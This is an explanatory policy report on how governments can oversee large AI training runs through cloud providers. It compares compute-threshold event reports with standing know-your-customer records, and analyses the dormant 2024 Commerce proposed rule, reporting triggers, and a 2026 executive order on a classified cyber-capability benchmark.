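# Compute threshold reports versus standing customer records at cloud providers

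## Training runs, cloud providers and two kinds of oversight

Governments can learn much about who trains the largest AI models from cloud providers, the companies that own data centers full of AI chips and rent them out by the hour. Some laws call them compute providers or infrastructure-as-a-service providers. A law can require them to help in two main ways. It can require a provider to identify its customers and keep a standing customer record, which holds identity information on every customer the law covers, whatever that customer does with the chips. Or it can set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a duty applies, and require the provider to send the government an event report when a customer crosses it. Banks have both kinds of duty. They have to identify the people who open accounts, and a US bank also has to report a customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash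 in a day.

### What a training run is and how to count it

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The model begins as a very large set of numbers, which the run adjusts a little at a time as it processes text, images or other data, until the model predicts the data well. Developers usually train a model in stages. Pre-training uses the broadest data and gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning then adapts it to particular tasks, and has usually taken far less computing. Producing answers for users also takes computing, called inference. One answer takes little, but Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a popular model's answers can add up to far more computing than its training took.

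All of this is arithmetic, and the usual unit for counting it is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A chip's speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. Pistillo and colleagues compare them to the distance a car has traveled and the speed at which it travels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out the sum that a provider would do for each customer:

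FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × seconds of use × number of chips

Utilization is the share of the chip's top speed that the job achieves. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a fairly small language model, gives numbers for every term. Pre-training took about 235,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, with up to 512 running at once over about 23 days. Each chip sustained 65.52 trillion FLOP per second, 21% of its peak. Multiplying 235,000 hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and then by that rate gives about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The later stages brought the total to only 5.7 × 10^22.

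FLOP is a more stable yardstick for regulators than chips or dollars, because chips differ in speed and prices fall every year. A model's abilities matter most, but nobody can measure them until the model exists. Pistillo and colleagues argue that a developer can estimate FLOP before a run starts, an inspector can check the figure afterwards, and more FLOP generally goes with a more capable model. A FLOP threshold also leaves out universities and small companies, since a run near the frontier costs many millions of dollars. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that FLOP is a rough guide to danger, that better algorithms can produce the same model with fewer operations, and that there is no agreed standard for which stages to count. They want regulators to use a threshold as a filter that picks out models for a closer look.

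### Why the largest runs need so many chips, and why developers rent them

US drafters have often put the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. At the rate the EngGPT2 developers achieved, one A100 would need about 48,000 years to reach that total, and all 512 of their chips together would need more than 90 years. A developer who wants to finish a training run that large this decade therefore has to use many thousands of chips at once.

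Data on real training runs support this. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI models, lists OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP over 95 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked figures, analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that put the hardware at around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The two accounts are consistent, and together they imply that each chip sustained about 10^14 FLOP per second, a third of its peak. Two years after GPT-4, xAI's Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 17 times as much, in 90 days. The extra computing came entirely from more and faster chips.

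Developers could in principle use fewer chips and train for longer, and the runs behind leading language models have been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. But Epoch AI estimates that a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms and start later. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute at about five times a year since 2020, so most of the increase has to come from something other than longer runs. A researcher at Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips.

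Buying that many chips is expensive, and they are useless without land, power, cooling and fast connections between them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, say AI developers so often rent because of the upfront cost and the economies of scale. They also note that large runs have needed chips in one place, which favors companies that already run very large sites. This has concentrated the market. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, though dozens of smaller cloud companies also rent out AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

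Some AI developers don't rent most of their computing power, though. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI labs presumably work mostly on their parent companies' chips, and xAI owned most of the chips it used before SpaceX acquired it. A law that covered only customers would therefore probably have missed Grok 3, the largest run mentioned so far. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by applying the same duties to companies that supply their own computing power.

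A second complication, particularly for event reports, is that a provider can easily count all the computing a customer does on its chips, but that total can pass 10^26 FLOP without any single run of that size. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that the run which produces a named model comes after a long series of experiments, data generation and unreleased models. OpenAI also used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference.

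### Know-your-customer checks

In a know-your-customer check, a provider verifies who a customer is and who owns it, before or during service. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued for adopting the practice from banking. They list information a provider might collect, including proof of incorporation, the names of directors, the people who ultimately control the company, and a short account of what the computing is for. A standing customer record is the file of results that the provider keeps after the check, if the law requires it to keep them for every covered customer.

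Know-your-customer checks don't require standing records on every customer. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would monitor how much compute each customer uses but run the full check only on customers approaching a compute threshold, which they suggested setting at about the level of GPT-4. The provider would keep the files from these checks itself and report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as strong links to a country of concern. A 2024 US proposal on foreign cloud customers would instead require an identity check when a customer opens an account.

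The same checks are much easier to apply to training than to inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), training involves large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, while inference involves a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by software. Monitoring each request would also intrude on the privacy of ordinary users in a way that monitoring each training run does not.

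### Collecting, holding and sending

The phrase "customer records" covers three separate steps: collecting information, holding it so that somebody can consult it later, and sending a copy to the government. A law can require any of these steps without the others. A provider could check a customer's name against a sanctions list and then discard the name, which is collecting without holding. A law could forbid a provider to delete billing logs that it already makes, which requires holding but no new collecting. A provider could also send the government a report and keep no copy.

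Heim and colleagues think cloud providers should in many cases keep information to themselves and hand it over only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, but that a very large training run may justify a mandatory report that nobody has to request. They also note that providers already log how customers use their chips, for billing and for managing their machines. A duty to count FLOP therefore adds less than it might seem. However, Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that no rule required US cloud providers to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats billing records and know-your-customer checks as separate mechanisms, and notes that each provider's billing data leaves out what the customer rents elsewhere.

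Words like "database" and "registry" don't make clear who holds the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "registry" for a log that data center operators keep of the jobs on their own machines. But in an essay that Pistillo and colleagues cite in favor of compute thresholds, Gillian Hadfield and others call for a "national registry" of large AI models, which a government would run. A critic who objects to a government database of cloud customers may therefore be objecting to a scheme that leaves the files with the provider.

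### Four arrangements

Most proposals come close to one of the four arrangements below, or combine them.

| Arrangement | What the provider collects | Who holds it | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event report only | Usage of all customers; identity of those that cross the threshold | The provider, for as long as it needs to count usage | One report for each crossing |
| Provider-held records open to request | Identity, and often usage, of every covered customer | The provider | Only what it requests, case by case |
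| Periodic reports on all large users | Identity and usage of every customer above a set size | The provider, with copies in government | A list on fixed dates |
| Government-held register | Identity of every covered customer, sometimes usage as well | The government | Every entry and every later change |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) shows that the rows are easy to combine. It proposes that providers log each customer's usage against a verified identity and keep the logs, that regulators inspect them at the provider, and that providers also report suspicious activity without waiting for an inspection.

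Suppose a provider has 5,000 small customers that rent eight chips each, and one AI developer that rents 50,000. Every chip sustains 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about three times the GPT-4 figure, and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP in a year. The developer crosses it after about 77 days. A small customer that runs its eight chips all year gets to less than a thousandth of it. (The small customers together use nearly four times the threshold amount, which is harmless as long as they really are 5,000 separate customers.)

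If only an event report is required, the government receives one report around day 77 and learns nothing about anyone else. If the developer stops on day 70, the government receives no report. With provider-held records, the providers hold 5,001 files and the government holds none. An investigator who already suspects the developer can request its file, and after an accident the files would help trace who trained what, but a large run that nobody asks about goes unnoticed.

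Suppose instead that the provider must report every quarter on each customer with more than 1,000 chips. If the rental began on the first day of a quarter, the government would receive the developer's name at the end of that quarter, about two weeks after the event report would have arrived. It would receive the name again every quarter after that, even if the developer had finished training and used its chips only for inference. It would also receive the name if the developer had stopped on day 70.

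A government-held register lets officials search 5,001 customer entries without going to the provider, but 5,000 of those customers have no part in large-scale training. If the entries list only names and owners, officials can't use them to identify the developer's run, because nothing in them shows its 50,000 chips.

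## How standing customer records work

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, proposed that American cloud providers keep identity records on all their foreign customers. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), has never taken effect, but it covers the handling of a customer's file from the day the account opens until the provider may delete it.

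### A rule written with hackers in mind

The idea began as a response to hacking, not AI. Foreign hackers were renting servers from US companies, attacking from them, and moving to new servers before investigators could get any records. In response, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtained an account. The order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

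Commerce asked the public for advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments. In October 2023, before Commerce published a draft, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order added requirements that providers make their foreign resellers check customers too, and that they tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with hacking. The 2024 proposal therefore combines standing customer records with reports of specific events.

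### Who counts as a customer

Commerce defined a customer as any individual or entity that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who own or control at least 25% of it or exercise "substantial control" over it. A startup with four equal founders would have four beneficial owners. With five, each would own only 20%, so the provider would have to determine who has substantial control. Commerce did not define that term and asked the public what it should mean.

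The services covered include any product that gives a customer processing, storage or networks on which to run its own software, including free trials and cheap virtual servers. They also include proxy services, which relay a customer's internet traffic through another machine. There is no minimum size, so a foreign student who rents one small server for a month would go through the same process as an AI developer that rents 50,000 chips.

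The duty to verify and keep records applies only to accounts with a foreign customer or a foreign beneficial owner. Commerce defined a US person as any citizen or permanent resident, any company organized under US law, or anyone located in the United States. A provider would need to keep a file on a Delaware company with a 30% owner in Berlin, because that beneficial owner is foreign.

A provider can't tell which applicants are foreign without asking all of them something, and Commerce's documents are inconsistent about how much it must ask. In its explanation of the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that providers would collect a minimum set of data from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones. The draft regulation, reproduced as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, requires the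 full set only from foreign customers and foreign owners and lets providers decide what to ask everyone else. Under the first version, providers would gather payment details and login addresses from millions of Americans. Commerce also asked whether providers should have to delete the data of customers who turned out to be American, but the draft doesn't require this.

### Collecting, checking and keeping the information

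Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program, a document that sets out how it identifies customers. For every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner, the provider would have to obtain:

- a name, including any other names a business uses;
- an address and the place from which the customer will use the service, plus, for a company, the country or state whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners;
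- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet address;
- an email address;
- a telephone number;
- the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) that the customer uses to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each visit.

A customer provides the first five items once. The IP addresses would accumulate for as long as the account stayed open, giving a rough history of where the customer was and when. None of the six items covers how many chips the customer uses, so these records alone would not reveal a large training run.

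Commerce left out national identification numbers because commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Those commenters also said that providers' practices varied, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. Much of the burden would therefore come from verifying what customers entered.

The provider could verify identity from documents, by other means such as looking a company up in an official register, or both. Its procedures would have to give it a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", a standard US banks already work under. If a company's identity remained in doubt, the provider would have to seek more information about the individuals behind it. It would also have to recheck customers' information periodically and require customers to report when they added a beneficial owner.

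Commerce's draft would not require providers to refuse every customer who failed a check. Each program would have to state when the provider would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when the provider would close an account after checks had failed. The provider might, for example, let the customer in with restricted permissions and monitor the account closely. This allowance is in tension with the draft's main rule, which calls for verification before an account opens, and Commerce asked for comments on whether to permit early access at all. Programs would also need a way to help honest customers who failed a check or had their details stolen.

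The provider would keep everything it collected, a copy or description of each document it relied on, and a note of how it resolved any discrepancy. It would have to hold these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. Commerce chose two years to give investigators time to ask for a file once they suspected an account. Only staff who needed the records for their work could see them, and outsiders would need a lawful reason to see them.

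### Resellers and exemptions

Many customers rent from a company that rents from a large cloud provider. Commerce would treat a US reseller as a provider, though the reseller could adopt the program of the company it buys from. US investigators can't easily compel a foreign reseller to hand over records, so Commerce would work through the US provider, which could deal only with foreign resellers that ran their own identification programs. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

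A provider could avoid most of this by applying for an exemption and showing that it ran a good program for detecting abuse. The program would need a list of warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or odd account activity, and a procedure for responding to each. Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and took part in industry efforts to share warnings, and would consult the heads of defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence before deciding. Commerce could withdraw the exemption at any time.

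The exemption is a large concession because a provider that held one would monitor its customers' activity and no longer have to keep verified identity files on them. Commerce apparently thought that good monitoring could serve much of the same purpose, but an exempt provider would still have to report large training runs.

### What would reach the government

| Information | Where it would go |
|---|---|
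| Description of the identification program and the tools used; number of customers; description of foreign customer bases; list of foreign resellers | To Commerce when the program starts, then every year |
| Number of foreign customers' accounts not yet verified, with the date each opened, the steps planned and the date it will close if checks fail | To Commerce in the same filings |
| The full written program, and those of foreign resellers | To Commerce within ten days of a request |
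| Names, addresses, payment details, login records and identity documents | Stay with the provider or reseller |

The provider in the earlier example had 5,000 small customers and one developer with 50,000 chips. If all were foreign and had passed their checks, Commerce would learn from the yearly filing that the provider had 5,001 customers and no unverified accounts, but it would not learn any customer's name. Commerce would learn the developer's name only through the separate report on large-model training.

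The yearly filing describes individual customers only when their accounts are unverified. Commerce wanted a timeline for each such account and any other information the provider had about its nature. It did not list the customer's name among the required details, but a provider could hardly describe some accounts without revealing who held them.

Commerce could mostly inspect providers' programs. It could read a provider's written program, assess compliance whenever it chose, and request an audit of the provider's procedures. No clause in the draft lets Commerce obtain a customer's file simply by asking for it. The AGORA text describes the records as a way to "facilitate law enforcement requests", so an investigator would go to the provider with a subpoena or a similar legal demand. An auditor would presumably need to see some files to test whether the checks worked, and Commerce did not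 specify whether the auditor could take copies.

The maximum civil penalty for breaking the rules was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual could go to prison for up to 20 years.

### Commerce's cost estimates

Commerce put the total cost to US companies at between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. Most of that gap comes from not knowing how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure assumes 25 cloud providers and no US resellers. The high figure adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, although Commerce thought most of them probably didn't sell cloud services.

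Checking one new customer takes 20 minutes of an operations manager's time, which costs about $39. Commerce assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed a check, so the whole industry would spend $71.5 million at the high end. Updating the written programs would cost slightly more, $72.8 million, because Commerce assumed that managers and lawyers might have to revise each one three times a year.

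These estimates don't fit the market that the Bureau of Industry and Security described, in which four large companies dominate. Each of those four probably opens far more than 1,000 foreign accounts a year. At $39 each, a company that opened a million would spend $39 million on checks alone. The tables also include the cost of checks only for new accounts, though the proposal covers existing customers too, and they don't list secure storage as a separate cost. But a large provider would automate most checks and spend much less than 20 minutes on each. The high total may still be about right, but only because it assumes too many companies and too few customers per company, and these errors offset each other.

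Commerce did not put a dollar value on the benefits. It said it lacked the data, and that hackers hide their activity too well for anyone to count the attacks that have exploited weaknesses in cloud services.

### The case for identifying small customers

Hacking needs very little computing power. An ordinary rented server might perform a trillion FLOP per second, so it would have to run continuously for more than three million years to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Yet it can send fraudulent emails, control malicious software on other people's machines or receive stolen files from the day it is switched on. Some misuse of AI needs almost as little. Adapting a freely available model to write scam messages might take eight AI chips three days and use about six millionths of the threshold.

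Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because a threshold low enough to cover a single server would have the provider identifying practically every customer anyway.

Standing records also have the advantage of being collected before anyone needs them. Suppose a hospital finds that somebody copied its patient files to an unfamiliar IP address three months ago. Investigators trace the address to a US provider and demand to know who was renting the server that day. If the provider asked only for an email address and took payment from a prepaid card, investigators may not be able to identify the customer. If it kept the file that Commerce proposed, they would have a verified name, the owners behind it, a payment source, and the addresses from which the customer logged in. They could also ask whether the same card had paid for other servers, and perhaps warn the next victim. The provider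 can't collect this information afterwards, because the customer has gone and has no reason to answer questions.

Records also make bans easier to enforce, because without identity checks a banned customer could open a new account within minutes under another name. The Commerce Department proposed a power to ban or restrict accounts for foreign persons with a pattern of hacking from US servers, or for people in countries where such hacking was common.

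### What the commenters objected to

Many of the 2021 commenters supported broad record-keeping, and most were worried about the cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security also reported an argument that identity checks would fail because malicious actors are "savvy enough to avoid" them. This is the most serious objection to the misuse case, because a capable hacker can use a stolen identity, set up a shell company or break into the account of a customer who has already passed the checks. The rule would also not apply to anyone who convinced a provider that they were in the United States.

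The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this point after the 2024 draft came out. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts to get into American infrastructure networks and went unnoticed for a long time. ITIF doubted that the scheme would stop such a group and feared that compliance would take staff and money away from finding real attacks. Volt Typhoon is a good example of what identity checks can't do, but it is unusually skilled. Less careful criminals who reuse a card or phone number are easier to trace, and Commerce had no estimate of how much rented-server crime comes from each kind of attacker.

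The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that Commerce had defined key terms too loosely to limit the rule to the harms it was meant to prevent, and had offered no substantial evidence that it would work. The rule's breadth follows partly from the misuse argument. If one cheap server is enough for an attack, a rule that exempts cheap servers would not prevent it, and Commerce rejected an exemption for small companies for much the same reason. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer, since Commerce admitted that it could not measure the benefits.

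Other commenters warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Some companies said their existing security measures were enough. Some wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure duties, while others asked only for a narrower list of products and providers.

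In 2021, some commenters asked Commerce to keep the rule consistent with European and Californian data protection law. The draft would leave the files with providers rather than the government, so each provider would hold payment details, identity documents and login histories that thieves would want. Providers would have to restrict access to the records and protect them, which would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it.

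### Dormant at the end of 2026

Akin Gump expected Commerce to issue a final rule. Commerce appears to have neither issued one nor formally withdrawn the proposal, so the draft seems dormant as of the end of 2026. The AGORA entry, based on a March 2025 copy of the text, lists the proposal as not enacted.

Commerce's unfinished rule has lost part of its legal basis. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, according to a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. Commerce had relied on that order for the reports on large-model training and the rules on foreign resellers. Executive Order 13984, from 2021, still stands. A March notice in the Federal Register (2026) that extended the emergency over foreign hacking lists it among the measures taken. Commerce could still finish the part on customer identification. It might also argue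 for some control over resold accounts, since the 2021 order covers people who sublet computing as well as those who rent it directly.

Since then the government has dealt with foreign cloud customers mainly through export controls. A January licensing policy in the Federal Register (2026) requires companies that receive certain chips in China to run know-your-customer checks, so that unauthorized people can't use the chips remotely. In November Commerce went further with a rule that closes a way around export restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a license for advanced computing equipment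 in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose parent is based there.

A data center operator can hardly comply with the November rule without finding out who owns its customers, so the rule will produce some of the same information as the 2024 proposal. But it applies only to advanced chips, and only where a customer from one of those countries gets a significant amount of computing, so it doesn't help identify a hacker who rents one ordinary server.

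## What event sets off a report

A law that requires event reports has to define the event in terms a cloud provider can recognize. Drafters have three main options. An operations trigger applies when a training run uses more than a set number of FLOP, such as 10^26. A capacity trigger applies when a customer gains access to chips whose combined peak speed exceeds a limit, such as 10^20 FLOP per second. A capability trigger applies when somebody expects or finds that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks.

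The same customer can set off one of these triggers and not another. The developer in the earlier example rents 50,000 chips, each sustaining 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and passes 10^26 FLOP after about 77 days, so an operations trigger at that level applies. The capacity trigger is a top speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, at which a cluster (a group of chips wired together to work on one job) could perform the same 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. If the developer's chips run at a third of their peak, as GPT-4's apparently did, their combined peak is 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, less than half the capacity trigger, and a law with only that trigger would not cover this run. Whether a capability trigger applies depends on a model that the provider has never seen.

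### What each trigger asks of the provider

With an operations trigger, the provider has to add up a customer's use, which is fairly easy with billing data, and then decide how much of it belongs to one training run, which is harder. Laws and researchers also disagree about what a run includes. According to Pistillo and colleagues, "training compute" usually means only the final pre-training run. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use while building a model could be two to four times what the training itself takes. A customer that has used 10^26 FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, and the provider can't tell this from its bills. A law could avoid the problem by counting everything the customer uses, but providers would then report customers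 that never trained a large model.

A capacity trigger is much easier for a provider to apply, because the provider built the cluster and signed the lease. It knows the answer before the customer performs a single operation. President Biden's 2023 AI order included a trigger of this kind, which required owners of clusters with a top speed of 10^20 FLOP per second in one data center to report them. (Commerce's November 2026 export rule has a related trigger, "significant" computing, but it requires a license, not a report.)

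A cluster's speed is a poor guide to how the customer uses it. A company that only runs models to answer users' questions might need a cluster fast enough to trigger a report, while a developer willing to wait can train on a slower one. Reaching the trigger of 10^20 FLOP per second takes about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and the 25,000 that reportedly trained GPT-4 had about 8% of that speed. A cluster with 40% of the trigger speed, running at a third of its peak, could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 90 days. Lowering the trigger enough to catch that run would also catch more companies that do no training. Drafters have to specify the number format too, since a chip performs more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers.

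Of the three triggers, a capability trigger is closest to what governments worry about, and it is the only one that could catch a small but dangerous model. It is also the hardest for a provider to apply.

| Trigger | What the provider has to establish | When it can know | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one run | How much of a customer's use went into one training run | From the contract, or as use adds up | Counting experiments or inference as training |
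| Capacity made available | The combined top speed of the chips it rents to one customer | When it signs the lease | Missing long runs on smaller clusters; including companies that only do inference |
| Expected capability | What the finished model will be able to do | Often only after somebody tests the model | Missing abilities that nobody predicted or tested |

### Section 7.308 of the 2024 proposal

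Under section 7.308 of Commerce's draft, reproduced by AGORA, a provider would have to report a "covered transaction", meaning a transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model whose abilities could help with cyberattacks.

The phrase "foreign person" excludes American developers, so a US company could train a model of any size on rented chips without setting off a report. The word "transaction" covers any transfer of value, whether completed or only proposed. The reportable event is therefore a deal, which might come months before the training.

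"Could result" makes the event broader still. The provider would have to report a deal that made such training possible, even if the customer never trained anything. Read literally, this works much like a capacity trigger for foreign customers, because renting out a huge cluster could result in a large model whatever the customer says it plans to do. Commerce's worked examples are narrower, since in each the provider has a specific reason to expect a large model.

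Commerce based its definition of a reportable model on the term "dual-use foundation model". This is a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The listed risks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating attacks on software and evading human control. A model would still meet the definition if it had safeguards that stopped users from reaching these abilities.

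A model would be reportable if it either met the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern", and also had abilities that could help with hacking. Commerce's list of such abilities includes producing disinformation and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. Almost any good language model can write a deceptive email, so the abilities requirement excludes very few of them.

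Whether a model was reportable would depend mostly on technical conditions that Commerce left out of the draft rule. It planned to publish them separately as interpretive rules, and any model that met them would count automatically. Biden's order had supplied an interim test for cloud providers, a training run of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a top speed of 10^20 FLOP per second. A test like that would let a provider compare numbers instead of judging what a model might do. The draft also doesn't make clear whether a model that failed the technical test could still be reportable because of its abilities.

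**Knowledge.** A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction, a term Commerce borrowed from the export-control regulations. Those regulations define the term to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a provider could not escape the duty by refusing to read its own contracts. Commerce did not prescribe a method for detecting training runs, but each provider would have to describe its tools and procedures for detecting them in its yearly filing.

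Commerce gave four examples of covered transactions:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's chips, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions.
- A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a reportable model.
- A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer. The planned model is too small to report, but changes during training give the company reason to believe that it will meet the conditions. The transaction becomes reportable at that point.
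- A US company trains a reportable model for a foreign customer on machines that it keeps in somebody else's building. The company that does the training has to report, and the owner of the building does not.

The provider would have 15 days to file a report, counted from the transaction or from when it learned of the transaction. The draft doesn't specify which date governs if they differ. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to the US provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict because the reseller's 15 days can start when it learns of the transaction, while the provider's 30 days start with the transaction itself. If a reseller learned of a transaction 40 days afterward, it could still report on time, but the provider's deadline would already have passed.

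**Contents.** The first half of the report identifies the customer. It repeats most of what the provider would already hold in the customer's standing record, including owners, payment details and login addresses. The second half describes the training run:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and finish dates;
- training practices, including the main type of AI chip;
- procedures for protecting the model's weights, which are the trained parameters and in effect the model itself;
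- any security breaches in the last four years in which somebody gained unauthorized access to weights or source code.

The provider would know the type of chip and perhaps the dates. It would have to ask the customer about most of the rest and certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete". If it later learned of an error, it would have 15 days to file a correction.

After receiving a report, the Bureau of Industry and Security could ask for more information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", and the provider would have 15 days to answer. The draft does not list the questions officials may ask or limit how many times they may ask. A single event could therefore lead to a long inquiry, and Commerce could learn far more about the customer than the initial report contains.

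### What a provider cannot see

Cloud providers usually promise not to look at what customers do with their machines. According to Egan and Heim, this limits a provider to general measures such as the number and type of chips a customer uses, how long the customer uses them and how they are connected. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Even telling training from inference can be difficult, since both can keep thousands of chips busy. The connections between chips offer a clue, because training needs fast links between many of them, but a provider can't tell from them whether the finished model can write malicious software.

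Commerce's examples avoid this difficulty. In the third and fourth, the company that has to report is training the model itself, so it can watch the model improve. In the first, the agreement includes the specifications. In an ordinary rental, though, the customer brings its own code, runs it and takes the result. A provider could ask customers to declare what they plan to train, and most would probably answer honestly, but anyone training a model for hacking would have good reason to lie.

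Customers, too, may not know in advance what a model will be able to do. Pistillo and colleagues describe how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 were almost useless at arithmetic until training passed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for nearly right answers. But the cause of the jump matters little to a regulator if a model can suddenly complete an attack that it used to almost complete.

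Testing helps once the model exists, but developers have no standard set of tests, small changes in wording can alter a score, and the model may have seen the test questions during training. It is also much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. If developers with full access to a model can't determine what it can do, a provider without access can do little more than guess. The provider might report every large customer as a precaution, or report nobody and argue that it didn't know.

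### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim wanted to spare the provider this judgment, so their proposal relies on the total computing a customer buys, which the provider can work out from its billing records without looking at code or data. They expected their starting threshold, about the level of GPT-4, to cover only a handful of models in 2023.

A provider often won't know in advance how much compute a customer will use, so Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the developer in the example would trigger the first warning on about day 39 and the second on about day 62. If it stopped on day 70, it would never cross the threshold, but the provider would already have begun its checks. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

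Few borderline cases were expected. A run at the threshold costs tens of millions of dollars, and a customer that needs thousands of scarce chips usually has to reserve them through the provider's sales staff. Most customers would therefore either use far less than the threshold or plan from the start to exceed it. This is a good argument for a threshold near the frontier, but it weakens as chips improve and more companies can afford a run of a given size.

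When a customer passes the threshold, the provider reports it to the government only if it matches the "high-risk" profile. Besides links to a country of concern, the profile might include sanctioned companies, customers with unclear sources of funding, and any customer that requests far more computing than developers typically use for the most advanced models. The last criterion would cover a record-breaking run by a respectable American company, which would otherwise go unreported. Its cutoff would also rise as the most advanced models use more computing, so officials would not need to keep choosing a new number.

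Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss dangerous models that need little computing, including some that could help design chemical or biological weapons. They argue that checking everyone who trains any model would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful. They suggest other safeguards for those risks, along with light identity checks for all cloud customers, like those the 2021 hacking order called for. Their full scheme would therefore include standing records on small customers as well as detailed files on the largest.

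### A classified benchmark in the June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The order sets no compute threshold and gives cloud providers no part in the process.

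The scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That provision doesn't mention mandatory reports, but the order doesn't create any.

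With this capability trigger, officials test the model itself instead of guessing its abilities, so they could designate one that needed little training but was very good at hacking. Because the threshold is secret, a developer can't easily design a model to stay just below it. But the secrecy would also make the trigger a poor basis for a compulsory duty on cloud providers, which would have no way of knowing when they had to report. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly in biology would not qualify.

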